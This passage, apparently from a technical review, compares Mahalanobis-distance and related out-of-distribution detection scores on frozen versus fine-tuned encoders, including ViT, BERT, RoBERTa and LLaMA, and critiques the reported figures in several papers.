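Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, give RMD a second justification. They start from a mixture model that always leaves some probability for an unseen class. If the classes share a covariance, lie far apart relative to their internal variation and have many examples each, the model's log-odds that an input belongs to a known class closely track the input's RMD. The assumption of a shared covariance is doubtful in practice, because they found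 that the covariances of ImageNet classes in a ViT's feature space differ by more than sampling error would explain.

### Which feature directions help

To see why MD struggles with near-OOD inputs, Ren and colleagues split it into separate contributions. If $v_d$ is the $d$-th eigenvector of $\Sigma$ and $\lambda_d$ its eigenvalue, the variance in that direction, then

$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}, \qquad l_d = v_d^\top (z - \mu_k)$$

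Each term is the squared distance along one direction, divided by the variance in that direction. For a typical ID input, every term is therefore about 1, whether or not its direction helps with detection.

For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, OOD images had clearly larger average distances than ID images in the 120 directions with the most variance. The averages were similar in the remaining directions, which still made up a large part of the total distance and obscured the difference. RMD reduced their contribution almost to zero, and AUROC rose from 74.98% to 81.08%. These two figures nearly match the results for a Wide ResNet, an older convolutional design, that Ren and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, and are not close to those for the frozen ViT. The cutoff of 120 directions therefore probably applies to the Wide ResNet and may not carry over to pretrained encoders.

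Ren and colleagues also simulated the problem. Their artificial ID data have two classes and 1,024 features. The first feature is centred at −1 for one class and +1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.25. For OOD inputs, it is centred at −3 or +3. The other 1,023 features have the same distribution for all inputs. The first feature separates ID from OOD almost perfectly, yet MD scored only 83.13%.

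One can predict that figure with a short calculation. A typical OOD input lies eight standard deviations from the nearer class mean, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. The useless features add about 1,023 to every input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. The difference between an OOD input's total and an ID input's total has a standard deviation of about 66. The signal of 64 is slightly smaller than that, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 83%. With RMD, the useless features cancel and the AUROC is 100%.

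A more direct remedy is to drop the useless directions. Ren and colleagues got an AUROC of 79.72% with only the top 76, not far below RMD, and adding more directions lowered it. But they chose 76 by trying every possible cut-off on the test data, whereas RMD has no such setting to choose.

Keeping only the top directions also doesn't work for every kind of outlier. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) had already tested this split on a far-OOD task, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the outliers. The nine directions with the most variance gave an AUROC of 88.09%. The other 503 gave 94.05%, slightly better than all 512 together (93.92%). When used to classify CIFAR-10 images, the top nine directions gave 94.1% accuracy, compared with 20.5% for the others. House numbers evidently differ from animals and vehicles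 in ways that have little to do with telling animals and vehicles apart. An unfamiliar animal is more likely to differ in the same ways that familiar animals differ from each other. This rule has exceptions, since *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) finds that the useful directions vary from one encoder to another.

The same contrast appears when the score ignores class labels. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that a single Gaussian detected SVHN as well as class-conditional MD did, with both scoring 93.92%. When Ren and colleagues applied the single Gaussian to CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it scored 52.88%, barely better than chance. With the datasets swapped, it scored 83.81%. Barkley and colleagues later used essentially the same label-free score with newer encoders, so the 52.88% is a useful baseline for their results.

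### The paired results

Besides the CIFAR and genomics benchmarks, Ren and colleagues used CLINC, a collection of short requests to a dialogue assistant. The ID requests fall into 150 intents, such as asking for the weather, and the OOD requests ask for things that none of the intents covers. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, describe how close the two can be. Their detector mistook "how old is Jennifer Anniston?" for a known intent in which users ask the assistant its own age. (They also found labelling errors, including a request for the day's weather forecast that counts as OOD.)

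The table gives AUROC for each encoder before and after full fine-tuning. Both scores use class labels each time, so the comparison isolates the effect of changing the encoder.

| Encoder and test | MD, frozen | MD, tuned | Gain | RMD, frozen | RMD, tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B_16, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 94.42% | 27.2 | 79.91% | 93.09% | 13.2 |
| ViT-B_16, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 84.88% | 99.87% | 15.0 | 89.73% | 98.82% | 9.1 |
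| BiT R50x1, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 86.70% | 94.57% | 7.9 | 89.87% | 94.94% | 5.1 |
| BERT, CLINC intents | 75.48% | 97.92% | 22.4 | 91.98% | 97.62% | 5.6 |
| BERT-style, genomics | 48.46% | 55.87% | 7.4 | 60.36% | 72.04% | 11.7 |

Fine-tuning improved every result in the table. With MD, though, much of the improvement on images and text made up for a weakness in the score rather than in the encoder. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, switching from MD to RMD raised the frozen ViT's AUROC by 12.7 points, nearly half of what fine-tuning added with MD. On CLINC, the same switch gave the frozen BERT encoder 16.5 of the 22.4 points that fine-tuning added with MD. BERT's frozen features already contained most of the necessary information, but testing only MD would have made the encoder look like a mediocre detector.

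The gap that remains with RMD still matters. On CLINC, a 5.6-point gap means that the frozen encoder ranked 8.0% of ID–OOD pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.4% for the tuned one. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the shares were 20.1% for the frozen model and 6.9% for the tuned one.

In genomics, by contrast, the gap between the frozen and tuned versions of the encoder grew from 7.4 points to 11.7 with RMD. RMD improved both versions, but it improved the tuned one more. A better scoring method makes frozen features look more competitive when the old one worked especially badly on them, but in genomics MD did badly on the tuned encoder too.

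After fine-tuning, MD was slightly better than RMD on CLINC and on both ViT tests. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on the ID labels makes most of the features useful for distinguishing ID from OOD, which leaves little for RMD to correct. Part of this account fits what Podolskiy and colleagues found when they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with more pretraining data, on CLINC and looked at individual directions. ID requests clustered tightly around their class means, and OOD requests stood out in the directions after the 150th, where ID requests varied little. The pattern was absent without fine-tuning. The class means are unlikely to differ much in those low-variance directions, so RMD would cancel some of the evidence that MD uses, as it did for the input at (2, 6). However, the AUROCs of the two scores differ by at most 1.3 points, and Ren and colleagues give no error bars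 for the differences.

Podolskiy and colleagues also tested a fine-tuned BERT on CLINC independently. It scored 97.3% with MD, averaged over ten runs, close to the 97.92% in the table. They saw little difference between class-conditional MD and the single-Gaussian version on fine-tuned features, which suggests that labels may not be necessary for computing the score once the encoder has been trained on them.

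### Doubtful figures and missing controls

The table leaves out BiT on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 because Ren and colleagues list the same results for the frozen and fine-tuned encoders, 81.37% with MD and 84.60% with RMD. Fine-tuning changes every weight in the network, so two exact matches are very unlikely, and one pair may be a copying error. The fine-tuned figures look more trustworthy because Fort and colleagues measured 81.71% with MD for a fine-tuned model of the same design. If the frozen figures are wrong, so is the claim by Ren and colleagues that BiT was the best frozen encoder on this test. CLIP was next best, at 81.83% with RMD. Ren and colleagues did not fine-tune CLIP because, they say, its training requires pairs of images and text, so it can't be included in the paired comparison.

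The 99.87% for the fine-tuned ViT on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 also looks high. Fort and colleagues reported 98.42% for the same design, from a network that classified CIFAR-10 slightly more accurately. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* repeated the experiment five times and got an average of 97.99% and a best of 98.49%. Using Fort and colleagues' figure would reduce the gain from fine-tuning from 15.0 points to 13.5, which would not change the conclusion.

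Without fine-tuning, the pretrained models scored below networks trained from scratch. The Wide ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 scored 81.01% with RMD, slightly better than the frozen ViT's 79.91%, despite the ViT's much larger pretraining dataset. On genomics, a convolutional network trained from scratch reached 68.98%, well above the frozen transformer's 60.36%. Ren and colleagues describe the frozen results as close to or better than those of networks trained from scratch, which overstates the genomics result. The large advantage on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 appeared only when they combined pretraining with fine-tuning.

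The experiments do not show which part of fine-tuning was responsible, because fine-tuning both trains the encoder further on the ID inputs and gives it their labels. Further training without labels would have separated the two effects for images and text. The genomics encoder comes closest to such a test. Its pretraining had already used the unlabelled ID sequences, so the labels are a more likely cause of its 11.7-point gain with RMD than added familiarity with DNA. Ren and colleagues did not test a linear probe either.

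### When to stop fine-tuning

The genomics results in the table come from the end of fine-tuning, which makes a large difference for MD. Its AUROC fell from an early peak of 77.49% to 55.87% by the end, even though accuracy on the known classes rose. Fine-tuning therefore improved MD's AUROC over the frozen encoder by 29.0 points at the peak but only 7.4 at the end.

The peak is unlikely to be due to chance, since Fort and colleagues report the same 77.49% with a standard deviation of 0.04 points over three runs. It is also higher than RMD's final 72.04%, so the best genomics detector was MD on a network whose training was stopped early. But choosing when to stop required examples of other unknown bacteria.

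Ren and colleagues found RMD more stable than MD on the convolutional genomics network. MD had deteriorated late in training, but RMD's AUROC rose with accuracy and then levelled off. It ended at 68.98%, above the 66.19% that MD had reached early in training. For that network, at least, one could train to the end and use RMD.

Ren and colleagues do not explain why MD declined. Yang et al. (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, describe one possible mechanism. When a network learns to classify data from a single narrow domain, nearly all the variation in its features can end up in the directions that separate the classes, and there are at most $C-1$ of these for $C$ classes. The other directions shrink for ID and OOD inputs alike, and distance-based detectors lose information. Yang et al. report that this also happens to networks with broad pretraining, and that FPR95 tends to rise as it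 does. With ten classes of bacteria, the genomics encoder would have at most nine such directions out of 512. Ren and colleagues did not measure this, so for their network the explanation is a guess. (Yang et al. also cite Fort and colleagues as finding that fine-tuning can weaken detection, which is nearly the opposite of their main result.)

Detection can also decline during training on data other than DNA. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned three text encoders on four classification datasets and tested them at intervals between 1,000 and 20,000 steps. Longer training made detection worse for every combination of encoder and score except MD on RoBERTa, and FPR95 worsened more than AUROC. The classifiers had converged by 3,000 steps and their validation loss did not rise afterwards, so the usual check for overfitting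 would not have revealed the decline. *Unleashing Mask* (2023) also reports that networks detect OOD inputs better at a middle stage of training than at the end.

Changing the score may not solve the problem. *Average of Pruning* (2023) found that, for several scores, AUROC could vary sharply between neighbouring checkpoints late in training. But *GROOD* (2023) measured MD's near-OOD AUROC over the last 15 epochs of training on CIFAR-100 and found a standard deviation of only 0.24 points. That window is too short to rule out a higher peak earlier in training, but the result shows that MD is not always erratic.

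Results can also vary between complete runs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports five runs of the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. With MD, the AUROC averaged 91.13% with a standard deviation of 7.86 points, and the best run reached 95.23%. If that was the highest of the five AUROCs, at least one run must have scored below 80% to produce such a large standard deviation. That run would have been no better than the frozen ViT with RMD, which scored 79.91%.

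## RoBERTa on text from new domains and from the same domain

Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped BERT detect requests that fit none of a dialogue assistant's known intents. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) found the opposite in most of their tests on RoBERTa. In those tests, the frozen encoder detected OOD text almost perfectly, and fine-tuning made detection worse.

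The restriction to "out-of-domain" text is important. In eight of the nine tests, the OOD texts came from a different dataset than the ID texts, with a different source and style. In the ninth, they came from the same dataset but belonged to other classes. Only the ninth test measures near-OOD detection as this report defines it, and in that test the frozen encoder did badly and fine-tuning helped a great deal.

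### Encoder, training objectives and tests

RoBERTa-base has about 125 million parameters. It puts a marker at the start of each text, and Uppaal and colleagues used the marker's feature vector, taken just before the classification head, to represent the text. They compared the frozen encoder with three fine-tuned versions, training all the weights of each for ten epochs (passes through the training data).

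The first version used cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. The second used task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT), which spends three epochs predicting hidden words in the ID texts before the cross-entropy training begins. The third added a supervised contrastive loss (SupCon) to cross-entropy:

$$\ell_i = -\operatorname*{avg}_{p\,\in\,\text{class of }i}\;\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

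Here $\ell_i$ is the loss for text $i$, $z_i$ is its feature vector scaled to length 1, $p$ runs over the other texts of the same class, $a$ runs over all the other texts, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when the feature vectors of texts in the same class point in similar directions and those of texts in different classes do not. All three versions use labels, so even the TAPT results do not isolate the effect of further training on unlabelled ID text.

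Uppaal and colleagues detected OOD texts with two scores, class-conditional MD and kNN, which used $k=1$ and vectors scaled to length 1. They call detection with the frozen encoder "zero-shot", meaning only that they did not fine-tune the encoder. Both scores still need ID texts, and only kNN with the frozen encoder needs no labels.

They also believed they were the first to apply distance scores directly to a pretrained language model, but Ren and colleagues had done so with BERT in 2021. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (Keyang Xu and colleagues, 2021) also computed Mahalanobis distances at every layer of a pretrained encoder without class labels, and fine-tuning was optional.

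Seven of the tests used 20NewsGroups, a collection of newsgroup posts sorted by topic, as ID data. The OOD texts included image captions, film reviews and RTE, a set of sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia. An eighth test compared long film reviews (IMDB) with short ones (SST-2). These datasets have the same two classes, positive and negative.

The ninth test split the classes of NewsCategory, a collection of HuffPost articles. The 17 ID classes included politics, crime, business and religion, and the 24 OOD classes included food, travel, sports and science. Uppaal and colleagues kept classes with similar meanings, such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture", in the same group.

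Uppaal and colleagues take their terminology from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021), which distinguishes background shift, a change of domain or style, from semantic shift, a change of class. Uppaal and colleagues label the seven 20NewsGroups tests "semantic shift", but the domain changes in those tests too, so a detector can succeed without responding to the new topic.

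### Results for the two kinds of shift

The table compares the frozen encoder with the version fine-tuned with cross-entropy. FPR95 here is the share of OOD texts that the detector wrongly accepts.

| ID vs OOD | kNN AUROC, frozen | kNN AUROC, tuned | MD AUROC, frozen | MD AUROC, tuned | MD FPR95, frozen | MD FPR95, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20NewsGroups vs RTE | 100.0% | 92.2% | 100.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
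| 20NewsGroups vs IMDB | 98.8% | 95.1% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| IMDB vs SST-2 | 96.7% | 86.5% | 99.6% | 89.3% | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| NewsCategory, ID vs held-out classes | 81.6% | 92.5% | 55.0% | 87.7% | 93.9% | 46.7% |

On 20NewsGroups against RTE, the best fine-tuned version, SupCon, had an FPR95 of 24.8%, while the frozen encoder had an FPR95 of 0%. The frozen encoder also had an FPR95 of 0% on five of the other six 20NewsGroups tests.

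The gap between frozen and fine-tuned models was sometimes smaller. Uppaal and colleagues also tested an encoder fine-tuned with another contrastive loss, proposed by Zhou, Liu and Chen. With MD, its FPR95 was 1.5% on SST-2 and 0.5% on both image captions and CLINC's out-of-scope requests. But its results depended heavily on the score used. With kNN, its FPR95 on captions rose to 85.1%.

On NewsCategory, the frozen encoder's FPR95 with MD was 93.9%, close to the 95% that random scoring would give. Fine-tuning raised AUROC by 32.7 points with MD but by only 10.9 with kNN. As in Ren and colleagues' experiments, much of the apparent benefit of fine-tuning came from a score that worked unusually badly on frozen features. Uppaal and colleagues did not test RMD, which had greatly helped frozen BERT on CLINC.

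The cross-entropy figures for NewsCategory are slightly doubtful. In the main table, the cross-entropy and SupCon rows are identical in all eight columns, and Uppaal and colleagues left them unchanged in the conference version. The epoch-by-epoch results suggest that the SupCon row is correct and that someone copied it over the cross-entropy row. In those results, cross-entropy scores 92.4% with kNN and 88.7% with MD, so the error hardly affects the comparison with the frozen encoder.

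A larger concern is that most of the results come from single runs. Uppaal and colleagues offer a table of three-run averages as evidence of stability, but every figure in it matches the single-run figure to the third decimal place, which is implausible for averages of fine-tuned models. Another of their tables appears to contain a second SupCon run with the same settings on 20NewsGroups against RTE, with an FPR95 of 34.9%, compared with 24.8% in the main table. Differences of a few points between the three objectives therefore mean little, though the gap between frozen and fine-tuned encoders is much larger.

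### An independent check on four datasets

Results from one same-domain dataset are limited evidence. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison with RoBERTa-base on four same-domain datasets, averaging over five random seeds. Two contain news articles (NewsCategory and AGNews) and two contain requests to dialogue systems (ROSTD and CLINC).

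| Same-domain test | kNN AUROC, frozen | kNN AUROC, tuned | MD AUROC, frozen | MD AUROC, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCategory | 65.9% | 84.8% | 57.5% | about 83.4% |
| AGNews | 69.3% | 75.9% | 61.5% | 73.5% |
| ROSTD | 96.9% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 99.7% |
| CLINC | 82.8% | 97.5% | 82.7% | 97.6% |

(The paper prints 3.41% for fine-tuned MD on NewsCategory, evidently a misprint. The 83.4% is what the average for the four datasets implies.)

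Fine-tuning helped on every dataset with both scores. The benefit ranged from under three points with kNN on ROSTD to almost 19 on NewsCategory. Chen and colleagues used only five ID classes for NewsCategory and averaged the distances to ten neighbours, which may explain why their frozen kNN result is about 16 points lower than that of Uppaal and colleagues.

Both papers use CLINC's out-of-scope requests as outliers. Frozen RoBERTa with kNN detected them with an AUROC of 100% when the ID data were newsgroup posts, but only 82.8% when the ID data were CLINC's own known intents. The encoder and outliers were the same in both cases, so an AUROC for frozen RoBERTa is of little use unless the ID dataset is also given.

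Chen and colleagues also tested changes of domain, and the frozen encoder again beat the fine-tuned one, though it was not always near perfect. With toxic-comment data from Twitter as ID and Wikipedia comments as OOD, frozen kNN scored 92.8% and the fine-tuned encoder scored 74.9%. With the roles swapped, they scored 79.5% and 57.3%.

Differences in text length may have made Uppaal and colleagues' tests easier. According to Chen and colleagues, the average 20NewsGroups post has 289 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 48 for RTE, 19 for SST-2 and 9 for CLINC's out-of-scope requests. IMDB reviews average 230, and IMDB was the only OOD dataset on which the frozen encoder's FPR95 was above 0%. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the encoder still reached 99.0% on IMDB with MD. But a detector that measured only length would presumably do well on several of these tests.

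It is also unclear whether a detector should flag SST-2 at all when IMDB is the ID dataset. A short film review is still positive or negative, so by the standard Zhang and colleagues apply to images, a good detector would accept it, and the frozen encoder's 99.6% would be a weakness. Chen and colleagues defend rejecting such texts as the cautious choice, because accuracy tends to fall considerably on them.

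### Domain clusters and class clusters

To explain their results, Uppaal and colleagues measured how the encoder arranges its feature vectors. Let $\mu_j$ be the mean vector of class $j$ and $\angle$ the angle between two vectors. Expressed in degrees, their three measures are

$$\mathrm{Dispersion} = \operatorname*{avg}_{i\neq j}\,\angle(\mu_i,\mu_j), \qquad \mathrm{Compactness} = \operatorname*{avg}_{x\,\in\,\text{ID}}\,\angle(z_x,\mu_{y(x)})$$

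$$\mathrm{Separability} = \operatorname*{avg}_{x\,\in\,\text{OOD}}\,\min_j\angle(z_x,\mu_j)\;-\;\operatorname*{avg}_{x\,\in\,\text{ID}}\,\min_j\angle(z_x,\mu_j)$$

Dispersion is the typical angle between two class means. Compactness is the typical angle between a text and its own class mean, so a lower value means a tighter class. Separability is how much farther OOD texts are from the nearest class mean than ID texts are.

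In the frozen encoder, the class means of NewsCategory were 3.1° apart on average, and the typical article was 9.2° from its own class mean, so the classes overlapped almost completely. The 20NewsGroups classes did too, with corresponding angles of 1.5° and 4.3°. After one epoch of cross-entropy training, the NewsCategory class means were 88.7° apart, and the typical article was 33.9° from its own class mean.

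Pretraining thus seems to place all the texts from one domain in a single tight cluster, whatever their class. Uppaal and colleagues relate this to a finding in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (Aharoni and Goldberg, 2020). Fine-tuning splits the domain cluster into one cluster per class.

If the known classes are politics, crime and business, a travel article belongs to none of them, but it also comes from HuffPost, and the frozen encoder places its features in the same cluster as those of the ID articles. Fine-tuning separates the known classes, so the features of the travel article can fall in the empty space between them. On NewsCategory, separability was 0.1° for the frozen encoder and 12.2° after one epoch of cross-entropy training.

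When the ID data are long film reviews and the OOD data are short ones, the frozen encoder's features form separate clusters because the reviews differ in length and style. These differences don't help a classifier separate positive from negative reviews, since length and style are much the same for both classes. If fine-tuning discards them, the features of a short positive review end up close to those of long positive reviews. Fine-tuning thus makes features more sensitive to class and less sensitive to domain, which helps OOD detection in the first case but hurts it here.

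Chen and colleagues tested the second half of this account more directly. While fine-tuning RoBERTa to classify SST-2 reviews, they repeatedly measured how well a simple classifier could predict two general properties, sentence length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, from the model's features. Both became harder to predict during training, while the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell. This is a correlation, but they also tried training methods that keep the encoder closer to its pretrained state. The most effective one, training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole model, cut the average FPR95 on domain changes from 81.0% to 60.3%. It also raised the FPR95 on same-domain tests from 33.9% to 41.6%, as one would expect if there is a trade-off between the two abilities.

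Detection can get worse even as separability rises. For 20NewsGroups against RTE, separability rose from 26.6° after the first epoch of cross-entropy training to 29.7° after the tenth, yet the AUROC with MD fell from 96.1% to 94.5%. This can happen because separability is based on averages. Suppose every ID text lies 10° from the nearest class mean, while 90% of OOD texts lie at 45° and the other 10% at 5°. Separability is then 31°, but the detector wrongly ranks a tenth of all pairs of one ID and one OOD text. If instead every ID text lay at 4° and every OOD text at 9°, separability would be only 5°, but detection would be perfect. Similarly tight clusters may explain the frozen encoder's results, but this is hard to check because Uppaal and colleagues give its separability only for NewsCategory.

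### Early stopping

Fine-tuning changes the features gradually, so stopping it at the right point might produce an encoder that classifies well and still detects new domains. The table shows results after the first and tenth epochs of cross-entropy training.

| ID vs OOD | ID accuracy | kNN AUROC | MD AUROC | MD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20NewsGroups vs RTE | 79.1% → 85.8% | 93.4% → 92.2% | 96.1% → 94.5% | 22.1% → 28.5% |
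| IMDB vs SST-2 | 93.8% → 93.9% | 89.4% → 86.5% | 95.1% → 89.3% | 25.4% → 61.8% |
| NewsCategory | 74.5% → 89.0% | 92.7% → 92.4% | 82.9% → 88.7% | 62.6% → 47.9% |

The case for early stopping is strongest on IMDB, where nine further epochs added almost nothing to accuracy and more than doubled the FPR95. Someone could have stopped in time by monitoring ID accuracy alone, without any OOD examples. On 20NewsGroups there is a trade-off, because stopping after one epoch lowers accuracy by almost seven points. On both datasets, the frozen encoder's FPR95 was below 1%, and much of the increase came in the first epoch.

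On NewsCategory, the best time to stop fine-tuning depends on the detection score. With MD, detection improved for most of the ten epochs. With kNN, AUROC rose from 81.6% for the frozen encoder to a peak of 93.4% after the third epoch, then fell slightly. Nearly all of that gain came in the first epoch.

MSP, which uses the classifier's output, behaved differently. On 20NewsGroups against RTE, its AUROC rose from 75.7% to 83.3% over the ten epochs, though it stayed well below both distance scores. A researcher who tracked only MSP would have concluded that longer training helps.

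### Keeping the frozen encoder

A linear probe would avoid the trade-off because it leaves the encoder, and therefore the distance scores, unchanged. However, Uppaal and colleagues report that a probe on 20NewsGroups reached only about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

The frozen features may still contain the necessary information. The 61% is for a probe "with TAPT", and it is unclear whether the hidden-word training had already changed the encoder. The only learning rate Uppaal and colleagues list is $10^{-5}$, which suits full fine-tuning but is very low for a new linear layer. If they also used it for the probe, 100 epochs may not have been enough, especially with class means only 1.5° apart.

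How one reads features from the encoder also matters. Chen and colleagues replaced the start marker's vector with an average over all tokens in the first and last layers. On the same-domain tests, this lowered the frozen encoder's average FPR95 with MD from 70.7% to 47.5%, closing more than 60% of the gap to the fine-tuned encoder's 33.9%. They did not try the same change on the fine-tuned encoder, so the size of the gap when both encoders use averaging is uncertain. Uppaal and colleagues also averaged over tokens and found almost no difference, but they tested this only on 20NewsGroups, where the frozen encoder had little room to improve.

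The results also depend on the encoder. On domain changes, the average FPR95 of the frozen encoder with MD was 29.9% for RoBERTa-base, 60.6% for BERT and 58.7% for RoBERTa-large, which has about three times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base. In all three, fine-tuning improved same-domain detection and worsened detection of new domains. These models are small by current standards, and the results may not carry over to much larger ones such as LLaMA.

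An operator who can afford to run two encoders does not have to choose between them. Chen and colleagues propose a score called GNOME, which averages the MD from the frozen encoder and the MD from the fine-tuned one after putting them on a common scale:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\mathrm{MD}_{\text{pre}}(x)-m_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{\mathrm{MD}_{\text{ft}}(x)-m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right]$$

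The means $m$ and standard deviations $s$ come from ID validation texts, so the method needs no OOD examples.

| Average FPR95 | New domain | Same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, MD | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Fine-tuned encoder, MD | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| GNOME | 36.9% | 36.1% |

On each kind of shift, the combined score is on average slightly worse than the better encoder and far better than the worse one. The loss is larger on NewsCategory, where the combined score's AUROC was 75.5%, about eight points below that of the fine-tuned encoder alone. If the operator expects only unfamiliar classes from a familiar source, adding the frozen encoder makes detection worse.

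## LLaMA language models before and after fine-tuning

The text encoders above have at most a few hundred million parameters. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, ran similar tests on LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. (These are not the Liu and colleagues who proposed the energy score.) LLaMA was a leading open model in early 2023 and is now several generations old, but the experiments are still useful because they compare the smallest model before and after fine-tuning and show how frozen features change with scale.

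### Features, splits and fine-tuning

LLaMA is a decoder, so it processes text from left to right and predicts each token from the ones before it. The first token's feature vector therefore contains no information about the rest of the text. Liu and colleagues used the last token's vector, which depends on the whole text.

For near-OOD detection, they took two domains, Banking and Travel, from CLINC150, the collection of requests to a dialogue assistant (called CLINC above). Within each domain, they treated half of the intents as ID and the rest as OOD. For example, a request to transfer money might be ID and a question about an account balance OOD.

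They fine-tuned only the 7B model on these splits, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices in each layer. This is not full fine-tuning, but it does change the features. They used the ID labels to train the model to write the name of the correct class.

They compared MD, MSP, energy and a cosine score. For MSP and energy, they used the model's outputs for the first token of each class name. They took the cosine score from Zhou, Liu and Chen, who define it by the most similar ID validation text:

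$$S_{\cos}(x) = -\max_i \cos(z, z_i)$$

The squared distance between two vectors scaled to length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. This score therefore ranks inputs exactly as kNN does with $k=1$ and scaled vectors, and like kNN it needs no class labels.

### Near-OOD results

The table gives AUROC on the two splits.

| Split and score | 7B frozen | 13B frozen | 30B frozen | 65B frozen | 7B tuned | Gain at 7B |
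|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MD | 89.6% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 95.1% | 95.8% | 6.2 |
| Banking, cosine | 89.1% | 90.3% | 91.0% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 7.3 |
| Banking, MSP | 72.0% | 73.9% | 73.3% | 82.3% | 93.6% | 21.6 |
| Banking, energy | 72.2% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 82.6% | 93.0% | 20.8 |
| Travel, MD | 89.5% | 94.2% | 92.6% | 95.9% | 98.0% | 8.5 |
| Travel, cosine | 88.7% | 92.2% | 92.8% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 9.1 |
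| Travel, MSP | 58.4% | 63.9% | 65.0% | 73.9% | 94.2% | 35.8 |
| Travel, energy | 63.7% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 75.5% | 94.8% | 31.1 |

Fine-tuning the 7B model improved detection with every score. The gains were very large for MSP and energy, mostly because an untuned model often fails to answer with a class name, so its outputs for those names mean little. The distance scores, which are a better measure of the features, gained between six and nine points.

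There are no fine-tuned results for the three larger sizes, so the gap between frozen and fine-tuned models is known only at 7B. On Banking, the frozen 65B model closed 89% of that gap with either distance score. On Travel, it closed 75% with MD and 98% with cosine.

The improvement with size was uneven. On Banking, MD did no better at 30B than at 7B, and almost all of the improvement came between 30B and 65B. With only one model of each size, it is hard to tell whether this is a general effect of scale or particular to the 65B model.

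FPR95, here the share of OOD requests wrongly accepted, shows a larger remaining difference:

| Split and score | 7B frozen | 65B frozen | 7B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MD | 56.8% | 25.5% | 23.1% |
| Banking, cosine | 58.7% | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| Travel, MD | 68.0% | 18.2% | 4.5% |
| Travel, cosine | 73.8% | 7.6% | 4.9% |

With MD on Travel, the frozen 65B model accepted four times as many OOD requests as the fine-tuned 7B model, although their AUROCs differed by only about two points.

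Using a larger model to avoid fine-tuning also takes more hardware to run. Liu and colleagues needed four A100 graphics processors to run the 65B model and one to run the 7B model. When they fine-tuned the 7B model on five labelled examples per class, the cosine score reached 96.2% on Banking and 97.4% on Travel, about the same as with the frozen 65B model.

RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on Banking scored 82.1% with MD. The frozen 7B LLaMA scored 7.5 points higher, but fine-tuning it still added another 6.2 points.

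### Far-OOD results

When the OOD texts came from other datasets, fine-tuning had almost no room to improve detection. With either SST-2 film reviews or 20NewsGroups posts as ID data, frozen models of every size reached an AUROC of at least 99.0% and an FPR95 below 1% with both distance scores. Fine-tuning the 7B model changed its AUROC by half a point or less, raising it on SST-2 and lowering it on 20NewsGroups. Frozen RoBERTa had shown a similar contrast between new domains and new classes within one domain.

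As with RoBERTa, differences in text length may have made the far-OOD tests easier. Saghir (2026) examined this problem in *Useful Features, Backward Scores* using Qwen3-0.6B, a small recent language model. One score based on the model's internal features separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 91.9%, which fell to 53.0% when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. On the same task, a different score, close in form to a single-Gaussian MD, had an AUROC of 82.8% before length matching and 84.8% after. Length evidently explains some strong results but not others, and Liu and colleagues did not control for it.

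### Why cosine distance and MD differ

MD needs enough data to estimate a covariance matrix. With one example per class, every example is its own class mean, so the estimated variation within classes is zero and MD can't rank inputs. Its AUROC was 50%. The cosine score needs only examples to compare an input with, and it reached 90.5% on Banking and 91.0% on Travel. With five examples per class, MD still scored eight to ten points lower. With all the data, the two were within a point of each other.

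Cosine distance has a different weakness. It compares directions from the origin, so it can work badly if all the feature vectors point in almost the same direction. MD is less exposed to this because it subtracts the class means and rescales each direction by its variance. Liu and colleagues measured the problem, called anisotropy, as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of different texts:

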